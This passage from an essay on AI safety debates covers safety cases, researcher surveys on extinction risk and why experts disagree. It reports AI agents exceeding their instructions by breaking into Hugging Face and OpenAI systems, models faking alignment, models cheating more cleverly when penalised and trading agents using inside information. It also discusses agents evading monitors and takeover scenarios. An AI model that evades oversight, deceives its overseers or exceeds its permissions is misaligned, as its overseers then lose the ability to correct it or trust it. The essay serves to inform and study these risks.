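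*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that developers could use to argue that an AI system is safe. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that, if it is able to, control measures are strong enough to prevent one. The third is that, if they aren't, the system is trustworthy enough not to try. The fourth is for AI systems that become much more powerful than people, when developers may have to rely on credible AI advisers who say that the system is safe.

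As systems improve, developers will lose the simplest safety arguments first. A model that can't break into anything needs no further safety case against break-ins, but in July OpenAI could no longer say its agents lacked that ability. It was relying on controls, which failed. The next argument, that the model is trustworthy, would depend largely on audits like Leike's. The last argument, which relies on an adviser's judgment, has the same problem METR had with Sol, because people would need grounds for trusting the adviser.

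Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and would ideally like an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Specialists in safety assurance are not yet satisfied with existing methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes limitations in how alignment researchers have built safety cases, and uses methods from other safety-critical fields to rework a safety case. That case covers models that only pretend to be aligned and their ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction.

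The definition also requires the case to be comprehensible. People could meet this requirement for a system they didn't understand if its safety depended on something simple, such as a physical barrier or a proof that Lean can check. Meeting it would be much harder if safety depended on the system's motives.

### When failures stop leaving a record

A safety case for a much stronger system would have to draw on experience with weaker ones, and that experience covers only the failures that people noticed. Suppose monitors catch 90% of clumsy violations and 10% of skilful ones. If agents commit 100 clumsy violations one year and 100 skilful ones the next, the number on record falls from 90 to 10, although the number of violations hasn't changed. A developer who saw only the records might conclude that alignment had greatly improved.

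The agents of July 2026 were skilled at breaking into computers but did little to hide their intentions from people, so investigators could reconstruct most of what had happened. The damage could also be repaired, since Hugging Face could replace its keys and OpenAI could rebuild its servers and lock away the model. A superintelligence that intended to resist correction might leave no records to investigate and no way to repair the damage.

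The incident is also weak evidence that stronger systems would try to take over. As far as investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and OpenAI had given them impossible tasks, a lot of time, and fewer safeguards than its customers get. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

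## What researchers believe, and the assumptions on which they part

Researchers who have read about the same experiments and accidents still disagree about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. Their opinions are good evidence of what informed people think, but weaker evidence about the danger itself, because nobody has yet observed one.

### A survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

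One question was about the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The researchers' median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, about half the researchers gave at least 10% and about a quarter gave at least 25%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers in an earlier round ranged from 0% to 100%. The 10% in its title comes from 241 AI models' answers to the same question. It isn't independent support for the researchers' median, because the models learned from text that people wrote.

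The low response rate could bias the results, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the sample. All the responses also predate the incidents of 2026. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the wording of the 2023 round's extinction question for encouraging alarming answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the survey says that misunderstandings have made its methods look weaker than they are.

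When a different study let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their own main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this is compatible with the AI Impacts result. Researchers can think existential risk is worth guarding against and still be more concerned about something else.

Answers to the extinction question are a poor guide to whether researchers think alignment is feasible, because they also depend on misuse and on whether anyone builds a superintelligence. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that people will build one and a 50% chance that it would then cause human extinction. Another is certain that people will build one but thinks the chance of extinction is only 10%. Both would answer 10%, although they disagree greatly about alignment.

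People also misquote the result. The question covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, and it didn't tell researchers to assume that development would continue. But in November 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

Researchers also disagree on policy, despite their concern about the risk. Most (72%) wanted more safety research, but 34% said that faster global development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said slower, and 29% preferred the current pace.

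Definitions matter just as much in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cause a loss that large.

### What divides the guests of one podcast

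Surveys like these record people's answers but few of their reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons that guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast gave for their views on AI between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined their work. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values, and added premises that a guest seemed to assume without stating. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

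For existential risk, the models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers. They judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other, then looked for the premises responsible. They called a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after people had settled the others. The expected share in the table assumes that people disagree about each type of premise as often as they use it:

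| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests disagreed more about what future systems will be like, and what will happen as a result, than about what AI can do today or what outcomes would be good.

A common pessimistic argument, made by twelve speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. These two groups may not disagree about alignment, since someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away might still believe that nobody could control it. Other optimists did address control, arguing that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather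 than evolved.

Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AIs could make the failures of a bad one recoverable. They also disagree about whether people's past success in finding countermeasures is evidence about failures that nobody can undo. But their conclusions could both be right, since LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

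One host chose all these guests, and the reasons people give on a podcast may not be the reasons they hold a view. The language models may also have filled in some unstated premises wrongly. Still, an earlier project in which opposing experts argued for months reached a similar conclusion about why they disagreed. Those experts barely moved closer to agreement, so identifying the source of a disagreement doesn't necessarily help to end it.

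### Whether decision-makers understand the system

People can have a firm opinion about a system they don't understand, which is particularly dangerous if they are deciding whether to release it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that the existence of a safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write coherent documents that nobody has thought through.

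Their proposed method requires a decision-maker to understand the decision, why it is framed that way, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. A written record shows that this argument is coherent, rests on evidence, fits what outsiders know, and uses only simplifications that are true enough for the purpose. A flat Earth, for example, is a true enough simplification for laying a patio but not for planning a flight to Tokyo. The decision-maker also lists what she does not understand and takes tests of her ability to explain, challenge and revise the argument, reason with it, and use it to make predictions.

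Barrett and colleagues applied the method to two examples. In one, a fictional robotics company wanted an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people, although the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The other was the argument in MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision and the system as well as the safety case. They also found that the robotics company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying AI model, which developers don't currently provide.

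Barrett and colleagues designed tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't clear that the tests can distinguish understanding from confidence. They add that knowing that people can't understand a very advanced AI may be useful. That knowledge would at least give decision-makers a reason not to rely on an argument that requires such understanding.

### Researchers who became less worried

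Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models learn from human text what people consider good and bad, and that further training easily makes them behave well by those standards. He says he is fairly but not fully convinced.

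Garriga-Alonso cites a test in which AI trading agents, under pressure to make money, received inside information about a merger. Some traded on it illegally, but almost none did when the instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost all did when the instructions strongly encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model using a lie detector that read the model's internals, and reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso also points out that, when he wrote, nobody had seen a model plotting to take over the world in its chain of thought.

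Later events partly support him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face explained their actions in readable English, as he would have expected. But many knowingly exceeded their instructions, which is evidence against his view that models misbehave mostly when they misjudge what people want. Training against a detector can also backfire, as OpenAI found with its chain-of-thought monitor.

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs the British programme on Guaranteed Safe AI, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that this estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. He finds current models better aligned than he had expected, and hopes that aligned but weaker models can monitor stronger ones.

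### Researchers who remain worried

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, also thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that researchers haven't yet encountered the hardest parts of the problem. Like Leike, he thinks success with models that people can still check is little evidence that they can oversee models they can't check.

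In early 2024 he estimated the chance that training would create a catastrophic problem in each of three ways. He put the chance from pre-training alone at 5–10%. By 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because large base models still seemed to predict text without pursuing goals of their own.

He gave a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned character. Researchers have since seen models pretend to share their developers' aims, but these cases were easy to detect because the models wrote out their misaligned reasoning. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide such reasoning better.

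He gave the highest chance, 20–25%, to reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. A model could score well on these by gaining money and influence, so training might turn it into an agent that seeks them. If the agent then pretended to be aligned to protect its goals, it would keep getting good scores, and training would no longer correct those goals. He thought developers had not yet done enough of this kind of training to learn whether he was right.

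In September 2026, after another Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at the pace of development, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Singh, he said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. His main worry was AI improving itself, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

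Paul Christiano has become more worried and now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In lectures in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. An introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises his evidence that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that some respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. He also thinks the Hugging Face attack developed much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or seek full control. Those are large exceptions, because agents without such aims would have little reason to attempt a takeover.

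MIRI has not become less worried either. In *The Problem*, its researchers write that if people built superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome would be human extinction. They argue that AI won't stop improving at human level, that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. They point out that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. TVW reports that Scher gave much the same warning in November 2026. The good behaviour of today's models does little to weaken MIRI's argument, because the argument is about far more capable systems.

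Researchers can work on technical safety methods without being confident that they will succeed. Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent AI debate, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda, who studies models' internals, puts it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both were among twelve current and former AI company staff interviewed by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews can't show what most staff think.

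### Five questions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is over five questions. One is whether people need a guarantee or would accept a low enough risk. Yampolskiy's argument assumes they need a guarantee, while the case for engineering assumes some risk is acceptable. Hubinger and Christiano don't need to demand a guarantee, because the risks they estimate are far higher than anyone would accept from a power station. The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but according to Transformer, he says companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from things like nuclear reactors. Reducing a 10% risk to one in 50 million, for example, would make a system five million times safer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks international cooperation and heavy investment in safety could cut the risk from misalignment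 to 7%, which would be a large improvement but still a very high risk.

Researchers also disagree about whether failures will appear while people can still correct them. Garriga-Alonso and Leike assume they will. Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, since models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. MIRI assumes the opposite when it argues that people will have only one chance. The repairs after the Hugging Face attack support the first view, at least for systems at that level. But if people used a misaligned model to design its successor, the model could pass on its own aims without seizing power itself, and people might not discover this until the successor was much harder to stop.

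The third question is whether models that behave well when people can check their behaviour will also behave well when people can't. Garriga-Alonso thinks they will, because models learn a broad idea of goodness from human text. Hubinger suggests that today's misaligned models behave like the AIs in fiction, which makes them easy to catch. More capable models might act as they think a real misaligned superintelligence would, and hide their aims much better. This is speculative, but researchers can investigate part of it by deliberately creating misaligned models and testing which kinds of training change them. Hubinger wants them to do this for training on long tasks before the problem appears in models that companies use.

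People also disagree about whether a system will work against its overseers. The podcast guests who say that AI lacks dangerous drives assume it won't. Hubinger, Christiano and MIRI think it could well do so, and Hubinger and Christiano base this on what training rewards, without assuming that AI has human instincts. Some arguments against control apply either way. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues would hold even for a machine with no goals, and the staff in Aguirre's story about the slow executive mean well. People who expect AI to be cooperative therefore still have to explain how they would keep control of it.

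The last question is whether people can trust AI helpers to do the checking. Garriga-Alonso relies heavily on this, since he expects each aligned model to help align the next. Greenblatt says basic methods of using AI for oversight have worked better than he expected, but he thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. Hubinger calls handing alignment research to AI "a very good plan", but doesn't think people can wait for it, because they have to align the helpers first and competing companies may not give the helpers enough time to solve the hard problems. He also wants safeguards that would let people get useful work even from a somewhat misaligned helper. Barrett and colleagues add that decision-makers would still need to understand enough of the helpers' work to judge it.

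### How the answers multiply

Moderate disagreements over these questions can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a system opposes its overseers, they fail to notice in time, and nobody can undo the harm. Its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. The values below are invented for illustration.

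| | Higher values | Lower values |
|---|---|---|
| The system opposes oversight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| This goes unnoticed | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The harm cannot be undone | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| All three | about 0.65 | about 0.01 |

The two values in each of the first three rows differ by a factor of 3 to 4.5, but the final results differ by a factor of 54. Settling one question might not make the two sides agree. If better monitoring persuaded someone with the higher values to lower her second value from 0.9 to 0.3, her result would still be about 0.22.

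The calculation leaves out catastrophes in which the system never opposes anyone, such as misuse or people gradually handing over power. It also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a probability of 0.012 would mean 96 million expected deaths, so even someone who assigns the lower values could reasonably oppose building the system.
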